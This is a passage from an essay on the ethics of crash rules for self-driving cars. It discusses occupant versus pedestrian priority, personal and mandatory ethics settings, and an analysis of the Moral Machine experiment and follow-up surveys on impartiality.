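Nearly everyone also thinks driving is allowed. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), most philosophers would reject a theory of risk if it implied that driving is wrong. If Jerry was allowed to go out, it seems harsh that he should lose his life for it. Kauppinen can reply that liability doesn't depend on having done wrong. That is consistent, but it leaves a rather small difference between Jerry and a sunbather who may have driven to the park herself and who eats food that came by road.

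A lot also depends on what the passenger would otherwise have done. Taking a robotaxi makes the street slightly more dangerous than staying at home would, but probably safer than driving would, judging by Waymo's record on pedestrian injuries. A commuter who has given up her own car to take one could fairly ask why she should be the person sacrificed.

A simpler objection, which doesn't require a theory of liability, is that the car's shell already protects its occupants. Zócalo Public Square, an online magazine, cites research showing that 80% of motorcycle crashes injure or kill a motorcyclist, while only 20% of car crashes injure or kill an occupant. These percentages are averages over all sorts of crashes, so they wouldn't be exactly right for any particular one, but suppose they applied to a car that must hit either a motorcyclist or a wall. If the car counted everyone's safety equally,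 it would hit the wall. To hit the motorcyclist instead, it would have to count its occupant's safety more than four times as heavily as his, which is far more than a mild preference. The objection also applies to the child in the back seat, because the shell protects her whether or not she chose to travel.

### Letting the occupant choose

The philosopher Jason Millar argued in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that occupants should often make the decision themselves. In his "tunnel problem", a car is about to enter a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in its path. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant. Millar thinks there is no right answer that an engineer could apply to everyone. He argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the occupant, and doctors leave those to the patient. A very old driver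 might always prefer to save the child, while many other people might prefer not to swerve. He accuses engineers who decide for them of "paternalism by design". In *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics* (2014), he suggested treating a manufacturer's failure to get the user's informed consent in such cases as a kind of product defect.

The comparison with medicine fails because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while an occupant who refuses to hit the wall takes the child's. Autonomy can justify letting people sacrifice themselves, but it gives them no authority over the child's life. Kauppinen takes a similar position. He would accept a setting for people who want to sacrifice more than morality requires, and free choice where only minor harm is possible, but not a setting that guaranteed the user's own survival.

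It does not follow that the law should order cars to hit the wall. In a discussion of the tunnel problem on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, one view was that a driver should sacrifice herself to minimise her chance of doing wrong, since few people would call it wrong to save the child. The reply was that people approve of this sacrifice because it is voluntary, and few would approve of forcing it on her. That is a fair point in Millar's favour, although someone who knows the rule and still gets into the car has at least accepted a small risk.

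Millar didn't want cars to consult their owners about everything, and much of what occupants care about has little to do with crashes. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes an invented case about a robotaxi passenger who is late for a train. The passenger selects "fastest route" and keeps asking the car to hurry, but it slows down near a school and later drives slowly past cyclists and double-parked cars. The passenger misses the train by three minutes and complains that the option was misleading. The setting had changed the route but not the safety margins. The complaint about the label is fair, but a setting that cut the margins would have put cyclists in danger because one passenger was late.

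The most detailed proposal for letting occupants choose is the "ethical knob" of Contissa and colleagues. It is a personal ethics setting, meaning a control that lets the owner or occupant choose how the car weighs its occupants against others. The basic version has three positions: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. In a more flexible version, the passenger picks a number x between 0 and 1 as the weight on each occupant's life, and everyone else's life gets a weight of 1 − x. For each manoeuvre, the car then calculates

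expected cost = weight × chance of death × number of people at risk

and picks the manoeuvre with the lower cost. At x = 0.6, the occupant counts one and a half times as much as a person outside. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing her and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving costs 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight costs 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 70%, going straight would cost only 0.28, and the car would drive into her, although an impartial car would still swerve. With four people in the car and two on the road, and the original chances, the costs are 1.2 and 0.72, and again the car goes straight. When none of the occupants is at risk, the knob has no effect, and the car minimises deaths.

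Contissa and colleagues think the knob would help with the legal problem. The passenger's own life is in danger, so the necessity defence may protect her where it would not protect a programmer. She could still have to compensate the victims, and her insurance would presumably cost more if she chose the egoistic setting. She sets the knob before any danger exists, but Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence may still apply because she foresaw the danger when she chose. A court could equally treat her foresight as evidence that she planned to put the risk on other people.

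At the dial's most egoistic setting, x = 1, other people's lives have no weight, so the car would kill somebody for certain to spare its occupant the slightest risk. Much milder settings also affect driving outside crashes. In the earlier example, the car would squeeze past the cyclist at any setting above 0.6.

Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, warns that a setting that absolves the manufacturer may leave the user solely responsible. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, reports Lin's other worry, that some people would choose settings based on racist ideologies. That is a good reason not to let owners rank pedestrians, but the ethical knob only lets them trade the safety of people inside the car against that of people outside. The trouble with the knob comes when everyone uses it.

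### One rule for every car

Suppose a car is about to crash and must kill either its one occupant or ten pedestrians. A person who is equally likely to be any of the eleven has a 10/11 (91%) chance of dying if the car protects its occupant and a 1/11 (9%) chance if it minimises casualties. Before she knows which of them she will be, she should want all cars to minimise casualties.

But she chooses only for her own car, and that choice affects her only when she is inside it. Other people's choices determine what happens to her on foot. Suppose that, over some period, she has a 1-in-a-million chance of being the occupant in such a crash and a 10-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives her chance of being killed, in millionths.

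| | Other cars minimise casualties | Other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises casualties | 1 | 11 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 10 |

Whatever other people choose, a car owner's risk is one in a million lower if her own car protects her. But if everyone's car protects its owner, her risk is 10 in a million, when it could have been 1 in a million. This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. Goodwill is unlikely to solve it, because an owner who gives up her own protection can't see whether anyone else has.

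Bonnefon and colleagues compare the problem with compulsory vaccination, which some parents resist to avoid a perceived risk to their own child, even though this puts others at more risk. Governments often deal with such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, and Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want them to do so here. They propose a mandatory ethics setting, a single legal rule for how all cars weigh occupants against others. It would minimise the risk of harm to people in traffic, and a car would sometimes sacrifice its own occupants to save a larger number of people. As Nyholm explains, Gogoll and Müller think people should want a common rule out of self-interest, not altruism, because it gives each of them the best chance of surviving.

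That works for the person in the table, but real people don't all have the same mix of risks. Let p be the chance that a person involved in one of these crashes is the occupant. She dies with probability p if cars minimise casualties and 1 − p if they are self-protective, so casualty minimisation is better for her if p is below one half. If she is equally likely to be any of the eleven people involved, p is 1/11, well below that threshold. A sales representative who drives all day and rarely walks might have a p above one half. It would then be in her interest to oppose casualty minimisation, and Gogoll and Müller's argument gives her no reason to support it.

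Some people never ride in self-driving cars, because they can't afford to or don't want to. When ten pedestrians are in the way of a car with one occupant, these people gain the most from casualty minimisation, since they can only be among the ten. But if there are four people in the car and one on the road, a casualty-minimising car kills the pedestrian. Someone who never rides could be that pedestrian but never one of the four, so in these cases the rule puts her at risk without any benefit to her. She would be better off if cars always protected pedestrians. Anyone who wants her to accept casualty minimisation has to argue that it is fair, or that more lives matter more, and she can answer, following Kauppinen, that she didn't put the car on the road.

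Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, doubts that moral theory can settle such conflicts. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Justice Everywhere, he compares them to disputes about abortion, on which reasonable people disagree and which politics has to resolve. He also thinks it nearly impossible for a car to be in a situation where somebody must die and still have enough control to determine who. In later work he defended letting passengers have a say in how their cars drive. He argued that even when people agree about what is right, the state has to ask how much to leave to individuals, who should be free to decide for themselves within reasonable limits. This argument is more persuasive for speed and comfort than for crashes, because the social dilemma is about where those limits should be.

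Several proposals combine a common rule with some choice. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* draws on research into how the presentation of options affects what people choose, and argues for a hybrid in which the law mandates the default settings. A default would probably help, since many people never change one, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to change it. Nyholm suggests setting general boundaries within which some people could be more altruistic than the rule expects. In effect, people could turn the knob only from impartial towards altruistic. Millar's old driver could still save the child, and nobody outside the car would be worse off because she had a choice. This approach would need an exception for passengers who haven't agreed, because a father who turns the knob also puts the daughter beside him at risk.

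*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings, arguing that they cause serious moral damage by programming a car to choose one human life over another. But leaving out the setting doesn't avoid the choice, since a car that always brakes without leaving its lane still puts the risk on whoever is in front of it.

### Whether a mandatory rule would cost lives

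The last argument for occupant priority is that, even if minimising casualties is the better rule, people won't buy cars that might sacrifice them, as those surveyed in 2015 said. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, a law that puts buyers off could cause more deaths by delaying their adoption than it prevents in crashes. Bonnefon and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't try to calculate whether it is true.

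Requiring self-driving cars to minimise total casualties could lead to more deaths than it prevents if the rule delays their adoption. In a hypothetical country, human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, self-protective cars would kill 100, and casualty-minimising cars would kill 98. If the rule delays the switch from human drivers by one year, 900 more people die that year than if self-protective cars had been allowed. The rule then saves two people a year, so it would take 450 years to make up for those deaths. Even a one-day delay would take more than a year to make up.

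If deaths fall in proportion to the number of people who switch to self-driving cars, the rule increases total deaths once it permanently puts off more than about one buyer in 450.

These results depend heavily on the figures. The recovery time in years is

length of delay × (deaths with human drivers − deaths with self-protective cars) ÷ (deaths with self-protective cars − deaths with casualty-minimising cars)

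and the bottom line of the fraction matters most. All the figures in this table are invented, and each row assumes a delay of one year.

| Deaths a year with human drivers | With self-protective cars | With casualty-minimising cars | Lives lost to the delay | Years to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 98 | 900 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 5 |

The difference of two deaths in the top row is based on the assumption that the rule matters only in rare crash dilemmas. If the same weights also determine how closely cars pass cyclists, the difference could be much larger. Nobody has measured it on real roads.

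Counting deaths also leaves out who dies. Stanford CIS (2013), the website of a law school research centre, points out that self-driving cars would change the identities of many victims, so some people who would have been safe among human drivers would be killed. A lower death toll doesn't automatically justify that to them. Kauppinen agrees that what he calls unjust harm should carry some weight, but doesn't think it should keep the cars off the road if the benefits are large enough and such cases rare enough. He also suggests that human drivers might take over in areas where a car is likely to hit people and would need to judge who had been reckless. Given Waymo's record, though, handing back the controls in crowded streets would now probably injure far more innocent people than it spared.

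The delay argument is weakest in its claim about buyers. The British answers to Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that buyers may dislike having any rule imposed on them by law. If so, the delay argument is an argument against compulsion in general and gives no special support to occupant priority. And if buyers do insist on self-protective cars, a government could allow such cars for a few years and tighten the rule once most people had stopped driving.

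Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car, so a rule that applied to robotaxi companies might hardly delay the switch from human drivers. If it caused no delay, it would save two lives a year without causing the 900 deaths.

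## What millions of respondents chose in the Moral Machine

Besides the occupants, the public is the obvious candidate to set a car's rules. The biggest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website opened in June 2016 by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. The team included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whose 2015 surveys had varied only a few features of a crash at a time. The website needed an enormous number of answers because it varied nine features at once.

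### Thirteen crashes at a time

A visitor to the Moral Machine website sees two drawings of the same self-driving car. Its brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays in its lane and another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the drawing that shows what the car should do. Each group has one to five characters from a set of 20 that includes a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying in lane kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three occupants, a man, a woman and a boy.

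A session consists of 13 of these dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 cover six attributes, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, fit or large, female or male, and higher or lower social status. For an age dilemma, the software picks pairs of characters, such as a boy and a man, and puts the younger on one side and the older on the other, so the groups are equal in number and sex. For a dilemma about numbers, it puts the same characters on both sides and then adds more to one side.

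Three more attributes vary at random in all of these dilemmas. Either group can be the one in the car's path. Both groups can be on foot, or either one can be in the car. The crossing can have no signals, or signals that make it legal or illegal for the pedestrians to be there. This produces 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each line-up of characters. With 1,421,927 possible line-ups, there are about 26 million dilemmas. More than a million of the line-ups are in the dilemmas about numbers, compared with 461 in those about age.

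Because the scenarios are generated randomly, researchers can estimate the effect of each attribute separately. For example, some respondents always spare whoever is crossing legally, but the young are as likely as the old to be crossing legally, so this habit doesn't bias the estimated preference for sparing the young.

### How clicks become a number

Awad and colleagues summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced this measure in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014) to study choices between options that differ in many ways, such as candidates in an election. In the Moral Machine, the AMCE is the average change in the chance that respondents spare a group when one of its attributes changes, for example from elderly to young.

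Suppose 200 respondents each choose between a young pedestrian and an elderly one. These numbers are invented.

| Who is in the car's path | Decisions | Young pedestrian spared | Elderly pedestrian spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young pedestrian | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| The elderly pedestrian | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Respondents spare the young pedestrian in 150 of the 200 decisions (75%) and the elderly one in 50 (25%), so the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The same decisions give an AMCE for staying in lane. The car stays in its lane when respondents spare the person who is not in its path, which they do 30 times in the top row and 80 times in the bottom row, or in 55% of decisions. It swerves in the other 45%, so this AMCE is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10.

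In the real experiment, too, every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one. If respondents spare the younger group in a share p of decisions, they spare the older group in 1 − p, and the AMCE is the difference, 2p − 1. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that respondents spared the younger group in about 74.5% of decisions, not 49%.

### The worldwide results

The actual result for age is 0.49. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the values for all nine attributes. The last column converts them into shares of decisions.

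| Preference | AMCE | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over occupants | 0.10 | 55% |
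| Staying in lane over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The top row helps explain how to read the others. Respondents killed the humans in about a fifth of the decisions between humans and pets, but it is hard to believe that so many people think pets should be saved over humans. Some were probably following another rule, such as always staying in lane or never hitting anyone who crosses legally, and others may not have answered seriously. So even a preference that nearly everyone shares can have an AMCE well below 1.

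The status result comes from comparing executives with homeless people. Awad and colleagues also calculated how likely each character was to be spared when alone, compared with an ordinary adult. A girl's chance was 15 percentage points higher, and a cat's was 16 points lower. The baby in the pushchair had the highest chance, and the criminal had a lower chance than the dog. The researchers stated that they neither endorse valuing some people above others nor suggest that cars should.

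Respondents favored pedestrians over a car's occupants only slightly, sparing the pedestrians in 55% of these decisions when dilemmas with crossing signals were excluded. They cared much more about how many people would die than about whether those people were in the car. A car that always protected one group, whether occupants or pedestrians, would therefore go against what most respondents chose whenever that group was the smaller one.

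After a session, 492,921 visitors filled in an optional survey about themselves. The researchers checked whether answers depended on age, sex, education, income, political views or religious views. None of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences or changed one by as much as 0.1. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly. More religious respondents were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets.

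Groups can share a majority preference even when many of their members disagree with it. If 60% of men and 65% of women make the same choice, for example, more than a third of each sex still disagrees with the majority. The surveys show that the disagreement among these respondents was not mainly between men and women, rich and poor, or left and right.

### Who answered

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers rather than a selected sample. They had heard of the website, often perhaps from friends, since it let people share their results. About 70% of those who filled in the survey were men, and most respondents were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The huge number of answers makes the estimates very precise (the standard error for age is 0.0008), but it does not correct for who chose to take part.

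Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the United States, where they could compare their respondents with census data. They divided people into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and had respondents in 280 of them. They then weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. For example, if women aged 65 to 74 with a certain income and education were 4% of Americans but 1% of respondents, each of their answers would count four times.

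The reweighting barely changed the strong preferences. The effects kept the same direction and order, except for the preference for pedestrians over occupants. A regulator weighing occupants against everyone else would most want to know that result. Because the preference was small and the sample was unusual, it is weak evidence that the public wants pedestrians to come first.

Reweighting also assumes that the people in a group who visited the website think like those who didn't. A retired woman who plays a viral game about fatal crashes may not be typical of retired women. The researchers also didn't reweight the data for other countries. Their worldwide figures weight each country by its number of visitors, so the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France have a large influence on what looks like world opinion.

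The researchers acknowledged that their data should not be the final word on what societies prefer, but argued that their respondents resemble the online, technically minded people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. That defence is more reasonable for a study of future customers than for a study of the public, which includes many people who will never ride in these cars but will have to cross the road in front of them.

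### Certain deaths and perfect recognition

In the Moral Machine, the car identifies everyone correctly and predicts with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the simplification to keep the experiment manageable. A real car cannot tell whether someone in a suit is an executive. It might estimate that the figure ahead is probably a child, and that swerving would give someone else a 30% chance of serious injury.

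Leaving out uncertainty makes it hard to use the results in software. A car that scores possible paths needs a weight for each person's safety, and an AMCE doesn't provide one. If all respondents valued a child's life 1% more than a pensioner's and cared about nothing else, they would spare the child every time, and the AMCE would be 1. It would also be 1 if they valued the child's life 100 times as much as the pensioner's.

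These two sets of values would make a car drive very differently. With the 1% difference, it would expose a child to a 10% risk of death to save a pensioner from an 11% risk. With the hundredfold difference, it would not expose the child to even a 1% risk to save the pensioner from a 99% one. The Moral Machine can't distinguish between them, because respondents never had to trade a small risk to one person against a larger risk to another.

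### A positive AMCE is not a majority

An AMCE combines how many people have a preference with how much it matters to them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that it can therefore favour the opposite of what most people prefer. In their example, which Imai (2020) presents in *Conjoint Controversy*, three of five voters choose mainly by party and prefer men only when the candidates' parties are the same. The other two always prefer women. Most of the five prefer men, but the AMCE favours women.

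The same thing could happen in the Moral Machine. Suppose three respondents always spare whoever is crossing legally and spare the man when the law doesn't decide. Two others always spare the woman. All five see three dilemmas that set a woman against a man. In one, only the woman is crossing legally; in another, only the man is; and in the third, there are no signals. The first three respondents each spare the woman once, and the other two spare her all three times. The woman is therefore spared in nine of 15 decisions, or 60%, which gives an AMCE for women of 0.2, even though three of the five respondents would rather save the man when all else is equal.

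It is possible to work out how far this could go. Someone who prefers to save the elderly, other things being equal, will spare the young in at most half of the dilemmas. This is because every dilemma in which the signals and lanes favour the young has a mirror image in which they favour the elderly. If q is the share of respondents who prefer the elderly, and everyone else spares the young every time, then at most

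p = q/2 + (1 − q)

of all decisions spare the young. Since p = (1 + AMCE)/2, it follows that q can't be larger than 1 − AMCE, provided that people answer consistently and equally often.

Given the average marginal component effect (AMCE) for the number of lives, at most 49% of respondents could prefer to save fewer people, so at least a narrow majority prefers to save more. For age, up to 51% could prefer to save the elderly, so the AMCE alone can't quite rule out a majority for them. Up to 90% could prefer to save occupants over pedestrians, so the AMCE shows almost nothing about which of the two most people prefer to save.

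These are worst cases, and more direct questions give a better idea of what people prefer. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked people in Britain and the United States about one attribute at a time. When respondents had to choose, 96.1% saved children over elderly people and 99.6% saved the larger number. There is little doubt that most people forced to choose would save a child over an elderly person.

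In the same survey, 87.7% saved women over men in a straight choice, whereas Moral Machine respondents spared women in 56% of decisions. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably arises because Moral Machine respondents had other things to consider, such as the signals. Many people may use sex only to break a tie. Reading the AMCE of 0.12 as a measure of popularity would therefore wrongly suggest that people are almost evenly divided about saving women.

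The ranking of the nine preferences also depends on how the researchers built the dilemmas. In the main data, the young always faced the old and women always faced men. Later, the website added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as women against women. Awad and colleagues left these out because they would have made the comparison between attributes unfair. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, fitness, sex and status. The AMCE for age would then fall to about 0.25, below the AMCE for crossing legally.

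### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not let respondents answer that a car should ignore people's ages. Bigman and Gray suspected this was why people seemed to want cars that discriminate. They pointed out that if a website forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

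Their main study had 2,352 respondents, about half from each country. Roughly half had to choose between two groups, as in the Moral Machine, while the rest could also say that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those given this option, 97.9% wanted men and women treated equally. For children and elderly people, 77.3% wanted equal treatment and only 22.2% wanted to save the children first. Equal treatment was also the most common answer about occupants and pedestrians, which fits the Moral Machine's near-even split.

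When the choice was between saving more people and saving fewer, 39.7% wanted the car to treat the two groups equally. This is odd because, if equal treatment means giving each group the same chance of survival, the car would kill the larger group half the time, and hardly anyone wants that. Some respondents may have thought that nobody would die.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues blamed the wording of the answers. The option to treat both groups equally did not mention killing, but the other two did, as in "kill children and save elderly people". They suggested that the equal option could just as accurately have said the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

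Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a follow-up with 843 Americans, they worded the equal option to mean that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But support fell to 61.1% for age and 17.9% for the number of people, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. The original wording evidently explains some of the earlier result, but for sex it does not explain most of it. In a final study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the other also considered personal features such as age and sex. Most participants (89.9%) chose the car that ignored personal features.

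Awad and colleagues also let visitors move nine sliders after a session to show how much each attribute should count, with the middle of the scale meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the middle for sex, fitness, staying in lane and pedestrians over occupants, but not for sparing humans, more lives, the young or people crossing legally. Surprisingly, people mostly chose equality on the social status slider, although they had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. The researchers concluded that choices in the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that respondents would not want cars to act on.

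However, the sliders are not a neutral test, because each one started roughly where the visitor's own answers had put it. In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict choices they had just made. That reluctance could have kept the preference for the young artificially high, but people still corrected themselves about social status, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

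Awad and colleagues also argued that respondents who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it and decided by something else, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. This is true, and it shows that many people did use age when they had to choose. But a person can save the child when forced to choose and still not want the government to require every car to put children first. The dilemmas were about particular crashes, whereas Bigman and Gray asked about policy, which would include a rule for all cars.

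### What equal treatment would make the car do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, which means that victims' personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality excludes some reasons for hitting a man rather than a woman, but neither it nor an instruction to "treat them equally" tells a car which of them to hit when it must hit one. The car needs a further rule, such as staying in its lane, choosing at random, or alternating from one crash to the next.

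To test these rules, the researchers asked 102 people nine questions each. Each question presented two potential victims (a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person) and one of the three impartial rules. Respondents could choose the rule or say which person the car should hit.

Overall, they chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. Staying in lane was the most popular rule at 76%, ahead of choosing at random (67%) and alternating (61%). Paulo and colleagues think staying in lane appeals to people because it involves no deliberate decision to kill someone. But in the Moral Machine, respondents kept the car in its lane in only 53% of decisions. Perhaps people don't care much about staying in lane for its own sake but accept it as a way to avoid choosing between a man and a woman.

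Ignoring age can't be the only rule, though. Paulo and colleagues describe a car heading for a mother and her child. Staying in lane would kill both, swerving left would spare one, and swerving right would spare the other. A sensible program would first rule out staying in lane, because that causes an unnecessary death, and then choose between left and right without considering age.

Respondents' answers depended much more on who the victims were than on the rule. They chose an impartial rule that ignored sex 89.5% of the time and one that ignored social status 73.5% of the time, but one that ignored age only 41.2% of the time. Together with the earlier studies, this suggests that people are less likely to support ignoring age when the car's actions are described more concretely.

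| Study | The impartial option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, main study | Treat both equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, follow-up | Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2025 | Stay in lane, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so the wording may not account for the whole decline. Still, across the studies, most people don't want cars to distinguish between men and women, and the slider results are consistent with this. Most people also reject distinctions by social status when a study gives them that option. Only age remains in serious dispute. In the 2025 study, 58.8% of answers favoured saving the child even though an impartial rule was available, but with 102 respondents that figure could be off by up to about ten points, so the true share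 could be slightly below half.

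## Whether public opinion should bind the car

A larger study might confirm that most people want cars to save a child before a pensioner, but it couldn't show that cars should do so. People who think public opinion should shape the software usually rely on one of two arguments, which are easy to confuse. The democratic argument gives the public authority over the rule:

1. The rule that self-driving cars follow puts everyone on or near a road at some risk.
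2. People whom a public rule puts at risk should have a say in it.
3. Surveys such as the Moral Machine give them that say.
4. Therefore the rule should follow the surveys.

In the acceptance argument, Awad and colleagues point out that people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' rules repugnant. They add that even if ethicists agreed on a solution, their work would be "useless" if citizens rejected it and stayed with human drivers. This gives engineers a strong practical reason to take public opinion into account, but not a duty to obey it.

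The democratic and acceptance arguments can support different rules. A mild preference that 90% of people share is a strong democratic reason to adopt a rule, but it may not matter at all for acceptance, because nobody would give up the cars over it. A furious minority might matter a great deal for acceptance if it could get the cars banned. Under the acceptance argument, the preferences that count most are those of people with the power to refuse the cars, such as customers and voters, and a homeless man who will never hail a robotaxi has very little of that power.

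The constraint also seems fairly loose so far, since many people already ride in robotaxis without knowing the crash rule. Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. They may be right, but a child's death would probably cause outrage under any rule.

### Being at risk and having a say

The claim that the rule puts everyone at risk is the hardest part of the democratic argument to dispute. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of turning left across oncoming traffic. Suppose each turn has a one-in-ten-million chance of injuring somebody (an invented figure). A driver making ten such turns a day would injure someone about once in 2,700 years. A fleet making a million a day would injure someone about every ten days. Whoever decides whether the fleet turns left therefore decides roughly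 how many people get hurt, which is closer to making public policy than to driving.

It is less obvious that everyone at risk should have a say. A weak bridge could kill commuters, but nobody polls them on how much steel it needs, because engineers can work that out. People at risk have a much stronger claim to a say in who should bear a danger that nobody can remove, since engineers can't settle that question for them.

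The public can have a say in many ways, though. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that a law can be legitimate in a democracy even if most people dislike it, provided the public had a part in making it, for example by electing the legislators. They count agreement with public preferences as one reason for a policy, which other reasons can outweigh. People's right to a say therefore supports leaving the decision to parliament as much as it supports following a survey.

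The weakest premise is that surveys give people this say. Voters in an election have time to hear arguments, know that the result will bind them, and can later vote out the people they elected. Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing a game and had no reason to think their clicks would bind anyone.

The philosopher Hubert Etienne thinks the problem is deeper. Rigley (2022) summarises his objections in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*: the respondents were unusually tech-savvy, they gave first reactions instead of reasoning, and nobody can check that their clicks reflect what they think is right. Etienne argues that adding up uninformed beliefs doesn't produce reasoned knowledge. In a talk also called *When AI ethics goes astray*, he described theories of computational social choice, which turn many people's choices into automated decisions, as a great danger to democracies.

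These are good reasons not to treat a survey as evidence of which rule is right, but they are weaker reasons to exclude the public from the decision. Elections also combine many uninformed beliefs, and hardly anyone concludes that elections have no authority.

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the website was wrong to ask what one car should do in one crash. An algorithm is a policy that every car will follow, so people should ask what the world would be like under it. Jaques argues that if cars always swerved away from children and towards the elderly, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid someone in the street, pedestrians would be safer walking in the street. A rule that sacrificed people for crossing illegally would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

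Jaques's car park example is exaggerated. A rule for unavoidable crashes would apply so rarely that most old people would never notice it, and they might still be safer than they are among human drivers. But Jaques is right that someone who spares a child over an old person in a drawing has not considered what it would be like to grow old among cars that all do the same. The democratic argument would count her answer as a vote for those cars.

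Even a perfect survey would not establish that public opinion should bind the car, because people can have a say in a decision without getting the outcome they want. The argument also needs the premise that the majority's view is decisive, which the Moral Machine researchers never claimed.

### What the researchers claimed for their data

The moral philosopher John Harris thought that they had. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he attributes a four-step plan to them. They would find out what the public prefers, use this to tell buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions, treat public agreement as a moral licence, and so gain permission to program cars that kill people outside to save the people inside.

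Awad and colleagues did not argue this. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy", but that manufacturers and policymakers should at least know about them. They also said policymakers need not let cars favour children, women, athletes or executives just because the public does. The last of Harris's steps doesn't match their results, since respondents slightly preferred to save pedestrians.

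"The Moral Machine experiment" suggests that the three strongest preferences it found, for saving humans, more lives and the young, could be building blocks for machine ethics. But the strength of a preference is a poor reason to build on it, because prejudices can be strong too. Savulescu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine website never asked people whether they would save their own ethnic group first. Smaller studies have found that many people favour compatriots over foreigners, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability.

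Bonnefon later said that the idea was not to poll people to decide what cars should do. In a passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, he sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists. But he regrets that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave citizens no chance to voice their preferences, especially on points where its specialists disagreed.

Harris also objects that the law already deals with killing one person to save another. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate their cabin boy, although they had acted to save three lives. In 2000, English judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins only after a long legal process. The operation killed the weaker girl and gave the stronger one a chance to live. Harris thinks instant preferences are no substitute for such a process. Paulo and colleagues reply that parliaments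 can change the law and may consider public preferences when they do. They add that both cases concerned particular people in an emergency, while a rule for cars is general and is set before any crash. Those replies seem right, but Harris still has a point about method, because the judges had to give reasons for their decision and people who click on an answer do not.

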